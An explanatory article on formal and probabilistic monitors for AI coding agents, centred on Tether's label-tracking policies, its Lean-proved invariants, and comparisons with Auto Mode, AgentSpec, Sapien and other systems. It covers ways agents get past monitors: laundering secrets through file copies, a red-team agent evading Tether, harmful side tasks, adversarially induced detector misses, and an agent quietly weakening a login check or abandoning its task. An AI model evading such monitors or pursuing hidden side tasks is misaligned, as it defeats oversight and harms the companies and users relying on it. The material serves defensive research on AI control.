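The two Cedar rules let the coding agent publish the passwords because the agent had first copied them into a file that it was allowed to publish. Tether, a research prototype from Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities, is meant to stop leaks like this. It attaches a label to each file, passes the label on when data moves, and applies its rules to the labels. In *Tether* (2026), Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues proved in Lean what one set of rules guarantees over a whole run, and tested the system on recorded runs of coding agents.

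A coding agent does most of its work by typing commands, which are hard to judge in advance. A monitor can tell what a tool call such as "read this file" will do, but not what a command such as "run this script" will do, because the script may open any file and contact any server. Running the command to find out might itself cause harm.

### A trial run for every command

Tether runs each command provisionally and decides afterwards whether its effects become real:

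1. It starts the command in a disposable layer on top of the file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into a scratch area. A local proxy holds any outgoing network request.
2. It records the command's system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel to open a file, write to it or contact another computer. A component called Isolate translates these into "abstract actions", of which there are 11 kinds, such as read, copy, delete and upload.
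3. A monitor written in Lean checks each action against the rules and the current labels. If it allows the action, it updates the labels.
4. If every action passes, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them. It decides on a network request when the proxy catches it, based on the actions so far.

The labels in the experiments have two parts. One gives confidentiality, in four levels from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. The other records whether the data is Trusted or Untrusted. Tether keeps a label σ(*r*) for each file or server *r*, and a label *T* for everything the agent has read so far. The symbol ⊔ combines two labels by taking the more restrictive value of each part. The most important updates are:

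- When the agent reads file *r*, *T* becomes *T* ⊔ σ(*r*).
- When the agent writes to *r* from its own context, σ(*r*) becomes σ(*r*) ⊔ *T*.
- When a program copies file *a* to file *b*, σ(*b*) becomes σ(*a*), or something stricter if *b*'s folder has a stricter label. *T* does not change.

The rule for copying keeps the monitor from being needlessly strict. A program can copy a sensitive file without the model receiving its contents, so Tether marks the copy but does not restrict the agent's other work.

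### One upload, two decisions

In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent has access to a company's inventory, which is Sensitive, and to a status report, which is Public. A rule allows the agent to upload a file to GitHub, a code-hosting site, only if the file's label is Public. The agent runs three commands:

| Command | Report's label beforehand | Decision | Report's label afterwards |
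|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

The two upload commands are identical, and Isolate infers the same action from both; only the label has changed. A Cedar rule applied to one request at a time would have to allow both or deny both. Tether would also deny the last upload if the inventory had passed through several temporary files, because copying a file also copies its label. It would still allow the agent to upload a file copied from a public template.

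Policies based on labels also need fewer rules than policies based on a log of past events. Dogwood, an extension of Cedar from AWS, supports rules about earlier events, but each rule must spell out the steps by which the data moved. If *m* actions can copy data, a chain of *j* copies can take *m*ʲ forms. With three such actions, covering every chain of up to four copies takes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns in Dogwood and one rule in Tether.

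The example rule is simplified. The full policy also checks *T*, so once the agent itself has read a Sensitive file, it cannot upload anything to an outside server. For the coding agent, this is the same drawback that ClawLess had. The usual remedy is declassification, an action that lowers a label. Sistla and colleagues left it out because their policy did not need it, though they say it would be easy to add. A company that added it would have to trust whoever decides when to lower a label.

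### What the proofs cover

Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker, so the monitor runs the same policy that the theorems are about. Cedar's developers, by contrast, have to test their production code against their Lean model. A company that rewrote Tether's monitor in another language for speed would need such tests too.

Some of the theorems hold for every policy in Tether's language. If one rule denies an action, adding another that allows it does not lift the denial. If a policy requires a second policy, nothing in the first can override a denial by the second. The order of the rules does not matter, and a denied action does not change any labels. These theorems protect people who write and combine rules from some common mistakes, but they don't show that any particular policy is good.

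The other theorems are about the policy in the experiments, which has 24 rules and many lists of exceptions. Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants, statements that stay true throughout a run. They hold for any starting labels and any sequence of allowed actions, however long:

- If the agent starts without Secret data, none ever reaches it.
- Secret data stays on the local network, and Sensitive data goes no further than the application's own services, such as its database.
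- Once the agent has read Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, it cannot gain administrator privileges.
- After such a read it also cannot change protected system files, apart from caches.
- Protected files without an exemption never change at all.
- No data goes to a server on the blocklist.
- If a task has a list of approved servers, the agent can contact only those, the local network and the application's own services.

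The proofs work by induction on the length of the run. For the invariant about Secret data, suppose that *T* is at most Sensitive before some action. Only reading a file or receiving data from a server changes *T*, and the policy denies both if the source is Secret. If the action goes ahead, the new *T* combines two labels that are each at most Sensitive, so it is at most Sensitive too. Since *T* starts at that level or below, it never becomes Secret. The theorem also establishes that labels follow data as it moves, so data that began as Secret cannot reach the agent under a lower label.

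To check an invariant, a language model tries to write a proof or find a counterexample, and Lean checks the result. Reviewers then assess seven statements, which is much easier than working out how 24 rules interact. They still have to review the exemptions and the labels. The theorems hold for any starting labels, so if somebody forgot to mark the password file as Secret, the invariants are still true but don't protect the file.

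### What only tests support

All these theorems are about abstract actions. They apply to a real command only if Isolate reports everything relevant that the command did. The evidence for this modelling assumption comes from tests.

System calls don't show exactly how data moves inside a program, so if a program reads one file and later writes another, Isolate treats the second as a copy of the first, even if the program ignored what it read. This makes missed flows less likely but causes some false alarms.

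Sistla and colleagues tested Isolate by fuzzing, which means running it on many randomly generated inputs. Each test starts from a chain of file operations whose correct labels are known. The fuzzer carries out each step by a randomly chosen method, then compares Isolate's labels and final decision with the correct ones.

They also ran a red-team exercise in which an agent built on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash tried to get past the monitor. Five of its ten tasks were to send out a sensitive file, and the other five were to change a protected one. Its success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether, as the researchers fixed the gaps that testing exposed. Each fix permanently removes a specific fault, while rewording a language model's instructions doesn't guarantee that.

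But the final zero is weak evidence about untried attacks. The exercise had only ten tasks and one attacking model, and the researchers had already used it to repair the system. A language model also discarded any action it judged outside Tether's scope, so the exercise did not test those actions.

Tether's trusted computing base includes Isolate, the tracing tool, the proxy, Lean's compiler and runtime, and the whole Linux kernel. An agent that took over the kernel could disable Tether, but a gateway outside the agent's virtual machine would still be in place. A company therefore has good reason to use both.

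### The replay experiment

Sistla and colleagues used recorded runs from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest has 88 system-administration tasks and four harmful side tasks. LinuxArena has more than 340 software-engineering tasks, set in ten copies of production systems, and 81 harmful side tasks. The agent did only its main task in harmless runs and also pursued a side task in harmful ones.

The researchers rebuilt each environment inside Tether's sandbox and replayed the agent's commands one by one. Every task had the same rules, but the researchers set the labels and approved servers separately for each one, using the description of the main task and no information about the side task.

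For comparison, they also tested Auto Mode on the same runs. Auto Mode is a monitor in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that uses a language model (here Claude Sonnet 5) to review each command before it runs. One configuration used Auto Mode's default rules, and the other added Tether's policy and the lists for each task to the model's instructions.

| Benchmark | Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
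|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto Mode with the policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto Mode, default | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| | Auto Mode with the policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |
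| Both | Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| | Auto Mode, default | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| | Auto Mode with the policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Tether has a clear advantage on MonitoringBenchHonest but not on LinuxArena. Auto Mode missed only three LinuxArena runs in one configuration and two in the other, so Tether's perfect score there could easily be luck. When its instructions included the policy, Auto Mode also blocked a third as many harmless LinuxArena runs as Tether did.

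Giving Auto Mode the policy reduced its false alarms from 155 to 55 but raised its misses from 29 to 37. Sistla and colleagues found that the model applied the list of approved servers inconsistently. It also judged commands by their text, which does not always show what they do. Its verdict on the same run could change between attempts.

Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files, and seven from contact with undeclared servers. In these cases the monitor applied its policy correctly, and it could ask the user instead of blocking. The other 17 came from commands such as a search of the whole disk, which opens secret files along with everything else. Isolate can't detect whether the agent used their contents, so it assumes the agent did. Real attacks are rare, so in ordinary use most of Tether's blocks would stop harmless work.

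### What 344 clean runs say about the miss rate

Zero misses in 344 harmful runs would put the miss rate below about 0.9% with 95% confidence under the formula for tests without a failure, but the experiment does not support such a strong claim.

One reason is that the researchers left out runs they could not replay faithfully, and then kept only those in which Tether could capture and model every action. So the bound applies, at best, to harm within Tether's scope. The researchers report that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs need a language model to inspect content, which no formal monitor can do. It is unclear whether these percentages are of all replayable runs or only of those outside the main test.

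Either way, the effect on the overall miss rate could be large. If a quarter of harmful runs need content inspection and Tether misses them all, its overall miss rate is at least 25%, however many clean in-scope runs the developer collects.

Other runs were out of scope because they used databases or background processes, which Tether does not yet model in detail. Tether can still detect when an agent uses them, so a stricter policy could forbid both. That policy would intercept another 36.3% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% on LinuxArena, but it would also stop harmless work that needs either one.

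Another problem is that the researchers refined the policy on benchmark traces, although the formula assumes that the test cases had no influence on the system under test. A language model proposed rules and the researchers tried them on the traces, repeating this until the policy satisfied the invariants without blocking too many harmless runs. If a developer revises a policy until it handles a set of runs well, its score on those runs is little evidence of how it will handle new ones. This applies to the false-alarm rate too, probably more so, because the researchers used it to decide when to stop.

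A developer could avoid this by setting aside half of the harmful runs before writing any rules. If the finished policy then blocked all 172 of the reserved runs, the bound would be about 1.7%. That is almost twice as high, but the tuning would not undermine it.

The runs also resemble one another. The 344 harmful runs come from at most 85 side tasks, and 199 come from just four. A monitor that blocks one attempt at a side task will probably block most other attempts at it, so the runs provide less evidence than 344 unrelated attacks would. If each side task counted as a single trial, 85 trials without a miss would give an upper bound of about 3.5% on the miss rate.

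None of this affects the seven invariants, because they are proved for all sequences of actions and do not depend on a sample. A safety case could therefore cite them as proved and make separate claims, with separate evidence, about Isolate, the labels and the harm outside Tether's scope. The rule engine might be a candidate for what Littlewood and Rushby call a "possibly perfect" component, but the monitor as a whole is not, because a single gap in Isolate could let a leak through.

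### Other rule languages for agents

AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a simpler rule language for agents. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, a rule can check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, take a predefined action such as slowing a car down, or have the model reconsider.

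Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec in three settings. It caught over 90% of a coding agent's risky programs. It stopped a household robot from carrying out any of the hazardous instructions, while the robot's success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. A simulated self-driving car obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios. The checks took a few milliseconds.

These are test results, and no theorem supports them. The checks are ordinary Python functions, so the meaning of a rule depends on unverified code. The researchers also wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the benchmarks, which raises the same worry as Tether's tuning.

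When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a few examples, they caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases. Some rules covered only the files named in the examples, and others were too broad. When prompted to prevent unsafe pouring, the model wrote a rule that banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant.

Researchers often write rules about the order of events in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "at some earlier time" to ordinary logic. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) calls it the dominant specification language in this field. *VIGIL* (2026) applies such rules to an agent's whole run and turns each decision into one solver query.

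A precise rule is of little use if the record lacks the events it refers to. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested five general rules on recorded runs. One requires approval before any destructive action:

□ ∀*a* (destructive(*a*) → ⧫ approved(*a*))

Here □ means "always" and ⧫ means "at some earlier time". On AgentDojo runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). With so few harmless runs, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 22% to 38%. The AgentDojo records contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type, and a keyword list would have done just as well.

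On a second benchmark, Kekatos and colleagues compared several monitoring programs, including one with a formally verified core. All flagged the same 347 of 483 attacks. Verification can rule out mistakes in applying a formula, but the unverified programs made no such mistakes here, and the misses had other causes. Tether has an advantage in this respect because it builds its own record from system calls instead of relying on a tool's logs.

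All these systems can use rules written in advance, but a general assistant's permissions depend on what the user asks for. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a Google system in which a language model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation, then writes a policy for that task specifying the permitted sequences of tool calls. For example, if the user wants to refund whoever sent them money last week, the agent must first list the transactions. It can then send money only to a sender on that list, and only in the amount that person sent.

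Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, and checked whether their policies allowed any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. Depending on the model, the policies ruled out 93–95% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks. This test is stricter than a replay, which covers only what the recorded agents tried, so it could usefully supplement Tether's results. But Sapien has no proved invariants and no human review of its policies, so its protection depends on a model translating each request correctly.

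### What no runtime monitor can enforce

Even a perfect monitor can enforce only some kinds of rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a policy. He showed that they can enforce a policy only if it meets three conditions:

1. The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
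2. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such a policy a safety property, meaning that some specified bad thing never happens. One of Schneider's examples bars a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it blocks sending in the second. He warns that the rule works as intended only if the definition of "send" includes every way of sending a message. Isolate has the same task in Tether.

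Information flow fails the first condition because whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and one run can't show that. In the CaMeL example, a program revealed something about a bank balance by emailing the word "rich", without copying the balance. A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that prevents leaks, but it will also block some harmless runs. Tether's false alarms from disk-wide searches are an example. A proof about the program, like the noninterference theorems for seL4, can cover all possible runs.

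A requirement that something good eventually happen fails the third condition. Suppose a company requires its agent to finish a backup. However long the agent delays, it might still finish, so the monitor can never declare a violation. Tether and Sapien therefore can't stop an agent from quietly giving up on its task.

A deadline such as "nobody waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. OpenAI's 35-second limit for its stop switch is also a deadline, so meeting it depends on how fast the switch works.

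*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) showed that monitors can enforce more policies if they can also hold back actions or insert new ones. Such a monitor could hold a customer's payment until the seller delivers. Tether similarly holds back a command's changes until it has checked them all. But these monitors still check one run at a time, so they can't enforce an exact information-flow policy either.

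### Harm that breaks no system-level rule

Tether's invariants also miss some harms that an agent can cause without exceeding its permissions. In the bug-report example, the coding agent weakens a login check, and its system calls could be the same as for a good fix. All seven invariants would then hold, even though the product would be less secure.

"Never publish a weakened login check" is a safety property, since the harm happens at a definite step. But it is hard to specify, because whether an edit weakens a check depends on what the code means, and nobody has a general rule for expressing that in terms of files and labels.

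Sapien's designers use a language model for questions of this sort, but keep each question narrow. A policy might use the model to check whether an email faithfully summarises a certain document. The model's answer can only add a restriction, so if it wrongly approves the email, the fixed rules about the email's recipient still apply. In their security tests, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker could pass every one of these checks.

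Sistla and colleagues suggest a closer link, in which a trusted classifier would report such events to Tether as abstract actions. The classifier might label an edit as "weakens authentication", and a rule could then stop the agent from publishing the file. The proofs about the rules would still hold, but only if the classifier is right. Any real classifier is sometimes wrong, so the safety case would also need a limit on how often the classifier's errors let a violation through.

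## Bounding the chance of a policy violation when detectors make errors

Tether's rules treat every label as certain. But when a classifier assigns the labels, such as whether a file contains personal data, some will be wrong. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) replaces yes-or-no labels with probabilities and calculates an upper limit on the chance that an action breaks the policy. Few researchers have tried this for AI agents. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* included only one study of probabilistic safety.

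The method has four steps:

1. Engineers test each unreliable tool on labelled examples and compute an upper bound on its failure rate.
2. They write rules for how each command moves data.
3. As the agent works, the monitor applies the rules to its commands and records which facts depend on which.
4. Before data leaves the company, a solver finds the highest probability of a violation that fits the bounds. The monitor blocks the action if this exceeds a threshold.

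### From test results to probabilities

Suppose a tool for redacting personal data fails on 5 of 100 test files. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its failure rate is about 10.2%, the rate at which the tool would have only a 5% chance of failing on five or fewer of 100 files.

In general, for *k* failures in *N* trials and a confidence of 1 − α, the bound *u* is the solution of

P(at most *k* failures in *N* trials, if the failure rate is *u*) = α

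With no failures, this gives the 3/*n* rule used earlier for 95% confidence. Unlike with some quicker approximations, the method's error rate never exceeds the stated level, even with small samples. But the trials must be independent, and the test files must resemble those the tool will process in use.

The rules require the chance that a particular file is sensitive, which differs from a detector's miss rate, the share of sensitive files it clears. Suppose 90% of the files in a folder are sensitive, and a detector has a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. About 31% of the files it clears would be sensitive. An engineer who used 5% as the chance that a cleared file is sensitive would understate the risk about sixfold.

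Some classifiers directly give the probability that a file is sensitive, such as 0.45. This is usable only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that about 45% of the files with that score are sensitive. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that guard models, which screen prompts and replies for harmful content, tended to be overconfident. High accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration. In tests reported in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), two of the most accurate guard models gave less reliable probabilities than a competing design.

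Solko-Breslin and colleagues let engineers enter a probability as a range, such as 0.3 to 0.6, instead of a single number. Their worst-case calculation protects only against unknown correlations, although they suggest that it also protects against poor calibration. If the true probability lies above the range, the final limit may be too low.

### Following uncertain data through a task

The rules are in Datalog, a simple logic language. In one example, an agent has to redact `a.txt`, join it to `b.txt`, copy the result to `res.txt` and send that file to an outside company. The rules for the files it creates along the way are:

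```
sensitive(i1)  :- sensitive(a), redact_fail.
sensitive(i2)  :- sensitive(i1).
sensitive(i2)  :- sensitive(b).
sensitive(res) :- sensitive(i2).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". Two rules with the same conclusion work as an "or". The final file is therefore sensitive if `b.txt` is, or if `a.txt` is and the redaction failed.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.9 for `a.txt`, 0.2 for `b.txt` and 0.1 for a failed redaction. They do not determine the probability for the final file, because that also depends on how often the events happen together. For events A and B with probabilities *a* and *b*, the limits are:

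- max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(*a*, *b*)
- max(*a*, *b*) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, *a* + *b*)

In the worst case, the redaction fails only when `a.txt` is sensitive, so the probability that both happen is min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1. These failures also never coincide with `b.txt` being sensitive, so the total probability of a violation is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the events were independent, it would be 0.272. A company that blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more would block this one under the worst-case calculation but allow it if it assumed independence.

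The difference can be much larger. *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025) presents Praline, an earlier system for this kind of problem. In the paper's simplified medical example, the chance that a patient with chest pain has heart disease is 0.07% if the inputs are independent, but 1.5–2.1% once the known correlations are included. Independence is also a poor assumption when the same redaction tool is run twice, since a tool that misses a name once will probably miss it again.

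### Two messages below the threshold

Another example adapts a rule from FORGE, a deterministic policy engine described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). The rule stops an agent from calling an outside service if the call depends on a message containing a certain company's confidential information. A user pastes in unreleased revenue figures for an internal project, then asks for a press release based on "these numbers". Neither message names the company. A classifier gives the first message a 0.45 chance of being about the company and the second a 0.25 chance.

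A monitor that applies a threshold of 0.5 to each message treats both as harmless and allows the call. But the call breaks the rule if either message is about the company, and the chance of that depends on how the two are related:

| First message sensitive? | Second message sensitive? | Independent | Worst case | Greatest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.1125 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Yes | No | 0.3375 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
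| No | Yes | 0.1375 | 0.25 | 0 |
| No | No | 0.4125 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| **At least one sensitive** | | **0.59** | **0.70** | **0.45** |

All three columns are consistent with the classifier's probabilities. A threshold of 0.5 on the combined risk blocks the call under independence and in the worst case, but not with the greatest overlap.

The worst case seems unlikely here because the second message refers to the figures in the first, so the two are probably either both sensitive or both harmless. The true risk may therefore be closer to 0.45 than to 0.70. If the company can justify assuming that the two are not negatively correlated, the probability that both are sensitive is at least 0.45 × 0.25, and the upper limit on the risk falls to 0.59.

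A threshold of 0.4 for each message would also have blocked this call. But it would allow a call that depends on five messages with probabilities of 0.2 each. The combined risk of that call is 0.67 if the probabilities are independent, and could be as high as 1 if they are not.

### Calculating the worst case

Applying the "and" and "or" limits one step at a time can overstate the risk. If an agent sends two copies of a file that has a 0.3 chance of being sensitive, adding the risks gives 0.6, but the chance of sending sensitive content is still 0.3 because the copies are identical. An exact calculation has to consider all the facts together.

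Solko-Breslin and colleagues do this with a linear program, which finds the maximum of a weighted sum under linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities of every complete combination of facts, like the rows of the table above. The program maximises the total probability of the combinations in which a violation occurs, subject to three constraints:

- Any combination that contradicts the rules has probability zero.
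- The total probability of each input fact lies within its bounds.
- No probability is negative, and all of them add up to 1.

For the two messages, the risk is 0.45 + 0.25 minus the probability that both are sensitive, so the solver sets that probability to zero and gets 0.70.

The exact calculation grows exponentially, because *n* facts have 2ⁿ combinations. The redaction example has six facts and 64 combinations, but 20 facts give over a million, and 50 give over 10¹⁵. Each new file adds another fact, so an agent would soon make the exact calculation infeasible.

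The faster version keeps only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, which is 1,275 numbers for 50 facts. Pairs are enough to express the rules, because any rule can be split into steps that each combine at most two earlier facts. An "and" step sets P(*v*) = P(*u* and *w*), and an "or" step sets P(*v*) = P(*u*) + P(*w*) − P(*u* and *w*).

Some sets of single and pair probabilities can't come from any real distribution, and ruling all of these out would again take too long. The faster version imposes a condition that every real distribution meets. It arranges the probabilities in a matrix **M** and requires **c**ᵀ**Mc** ≥ 0 for every list of weights **c**. For a real distribution, **c**ᵀ**Mc** is the average of a squared quantity, so it can't be negative. An optimization problem with this kind of constraint is a semidefinite program, which standard solvers handle in time that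 grows only polynomially with its size.

The proof that the answer is still a valid upper limit is short:

1. Take any distribution that the exact program allows.
2. Its single and pair probabilities satisfy every constraint of the faster program and give the same chance of a violation.
3. The faster program therefore covers every case that the exact one does, and perhaps some impossible ones, so its maximum is at least as high.

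A monitor that uses the faster program blocks every action that the exact calculation would block, and may block some others too.

The published constraints are looser than necessary because they don't require the probability that two facts are both true to be at least zero and no higher than the probability of either fact alone. As written, they give bounds of about 0.80 for the two messages and 0.50 for the redaction example. These bounds are valid, but adding the missing constraints tightens them to the exact values of 0.70 and 0.30. The published benchmark results are so close to exact that the researchers' software probably includes similar constraints.

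### Benchmark results

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the method on 197 recorded agent runs from Intercode-NL2Bash, a benchmark of terminal commands, and 377 from ATBench, which covers a wider range of tools. They also used six tasks from Praline's benchmarks about side channels in cryptographic software. They compared it with three alternatives:

- Praline, which also finds valid limits but uses a slower search.
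- Random sampling that treats all inputs as independent.
- A deterministic engine that applies a threshold to each input separately.

"Security" here is the share of actions above the risk threshold that a method blocked. "Utility" is the share of blocked actions that really were above it. For the agent runs, the exact linear program determined which actions these were. With a threshold of 0.5, the results were:

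| Method | Intercode: utility / security | ATBench: utility / security | Side channels: utility / security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite program | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Praline | 97.9% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Sampling under independence | 100% / 70.2% | 100% / 91.9% | 100% / 81.0% |
| Separate thresholds | 100% / 70.2% | 100% / 95.0% | 100% / 14.3% |

The new method also had perfect security at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8. Its lowest utility was 98.3%, on ATBench at 0.8, where Praline scored 99.6%.

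The perfect security scores follow from the proof, so the experiment mainly measures utility and speed. It provides little evidence about real leaks. The researchers generated the detectors' probabilities and the redaction failure rates at random, and they left out agent runs with more than 12 input facts and rules because the exact program could not handle them. The Intercode runs sent no data out, so the researchers added a sharing step to the end of each. The results therefore show that the fast calculation closely matches the exact one on small problems with invented error rates.

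On average, the semidefinite program took 0.22 seconds on Intercode and 0.30 seconds on ATBench, compared with 1.0 and 7.2 seconds for Praline. It was slower on the side-channel tasks, taking 1.9 seconds compared with Praline's 0.33, because the known correlations added constraints. A delay of 0.3 seconds before an outgoing message would hardly matter to an agent that waits several seconds for each reply from its model.

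Assuming independence can also make a monitor too strict. In another test on Intercode, the researchers declared all input files positively correlated and all redactions independent. With a threshold of 0.2, utility fell to 60.6% with sampling under independence but was 98.2% with the semidefinite program. The published condition for positive correlation also permits independence, and independence could not produce such a large drop, so this test presumably used a stricter condition.

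Long tasks are a more serious problem. If an agent merges 20 files that each have a 5% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case risk is 100%, compared with 64% if the chances are independent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their limit can rise towards 1 in this way. A coding agent may read 20 files in a few minutes, so the company would need evidence about correlations to keep the monitor from blocking nearly everything.

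The method also needs a rule for every command, and the researchers had to model some commands by hand. Agents often write their own scripts, which nobody can model in advance, though tracing the scripts as Tether does might help.

### Detectors that fail together

AI models tend to make the same mistakes, which is a reason to allow for any correlation between detectors' errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Each model was wrong on roughly 30% of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong together on fewer than one item, but this happened on 51.

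Kohli converts the average correlation between two models' errors, φ, into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

With *k* = 9 models and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. People often disagree about these sentences too, so the figure may differ for a clearer task such as spotting passwords, but Kohli found a similar figure when the models chose the better of two AI replies.

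Buying detectors from different companies may not make their errors much less correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found about as much correlation between AI judges from different providers as between those from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even different kinds of models, language models and specialised decision models, can share the same errors.

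Suppose the coding agent's company has two monitors that each miss 5% of harmful messages. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.25% of them. In the worst case, both miss 5%, the same as with one monitor. The company can get a tighter bound by running both monitors on the same harmful messages and counting how often both fail. If both miss 5 of 1,000, the Clopper-Pearson bound on their joint miss rate is about 1.0%, and this requires no assumption about how their errors are related.

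### When an attacker can influence the errors

Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that an attacker can influence the agent's instructions and data, and knows the policy and the tools' failure rates. But the attacker must not be able to change those rates. They offer two ways to justify this:

- The tools work in a clean environment, where failures come from outside events or where all inputs to the classifiers come from trusted sources.
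- The tools are robust to the changes an attacker could make, for example because of how their developers trained them.

They leave the testing of this assumption to others, although the whole calculation depends on it.

The clean-environment argument could work for files that the company's staff wrote and a classifier scanned before the agent could access them. The agent then can't disguise the contents, and the rules track any copies it makes. The argument fails for bug reports, web pages and anything the agent writes, since an attacker may control the text the classifier reads.

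It can also fail when nobody tampers with a file. Suppose a redaction tool fails on 1% of 10,000 files. An agent that can read the redacted versions can look for one of the 100 failures and send that file. The chance that redaction failed on it is 100%, but the monitor would still use 1% as that chance.

The evidence for robustness is also weak. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested 11 AI judges on 35 harmful instructions with a short piece of misleading text added. The miss rates of eight judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. Ray also proves that if an attack can raise the chance of a miss by at most η at each check, the limit on the risk over *H* checks may have to rise by *H* × η. If η is 0.2, the limit could reach 100% after five checks, which would make it useless.

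The company could instead measure the failure rate under attack and use that in the calculation. The resulting limit would cover attacks like those in the test, but it would be much higher, and the monitor would block more harmless work.

### Confidence in the final limit

A Clopper-Pearson bound at 95% confidence has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If a calculation uses ten such bounds, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 50%, or about 40% if the tests are independent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues call their limits rigorous, but they don't give a confidence level for a limit that combines several estimates.

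Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, faced this problem when estimating how often the camera in a car's emergency braking system detects an obstacle at each distance. They divided the allowed error among the estimates. For 95% confidence that ten bounds all hold, each bound needs 99.5% confidence. With 300 tests and no failures, this moderately raises the bound on a tool's failure rate, from 1.0% to about 1.75%. Only the number of separate estimates matters, so a tool that runs 1,000 times still needs just one bound.

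Another approach, tried in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), computes a single confidence interval for the whole system's risk directly from the test counts.

Cleaveland and colleagues also point out that each bound covers only an average. A redaction tool that fails on 40% of spreadsheets and 1% of other files would fail on about 5% of a test set in which one file in ten is a spreadsheet. The tool would fail much more often for an agent that works mainly on spreadsheets. Engineers can compute a separate bound for each type of file, but each bound would rest on fewer tests, and they would have more bounds to combine.

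Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, keep the uncertainty about the data separate from the risk itself. A safety case could state the result for one action in the same way:

> With 95% confidence in the test results, the probability that this action sends out sensitive data is at most 20%, no matter how the detectors' errors are correlated. This bound holds only if the files resemble the test files and no attacker can influence the errors.

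Peper and colleagues require new data when the environment changes, and the company would also need new data after moving its coding agent to a new kind of project.

A decision-maker who wants a single figure has to add the 5% doubt to the 20% risk. For the coding agent, that sum must stay below the target of 1 in 10,000. If the company split the target equally between the doubt and the risk, it would need nearly 200,000 tests without a failure for one tool that the agent uses once, or about 600 million if the agent relied on that tool in each of 3,000 tasks. The method is therefore better suited to catching unusually risky actions than to showing that a long deployment meets such a strict target.

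## Conformal guarantees on a monitor's misses and false alarms

The Clopper-Pearson bound measures the error rate of a detector that already has a fixed rule for what to flag. Most AI monitors instead give each case a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a score raises an alarm. A conformal method sets this threshold from labelled examples so that an error rate stays below a chosen target. It assumes nothing about the shape of the scores' distribution and works even for a poor monitor, but keeping a poor monitor's misses rare requires flagging nearly everything.

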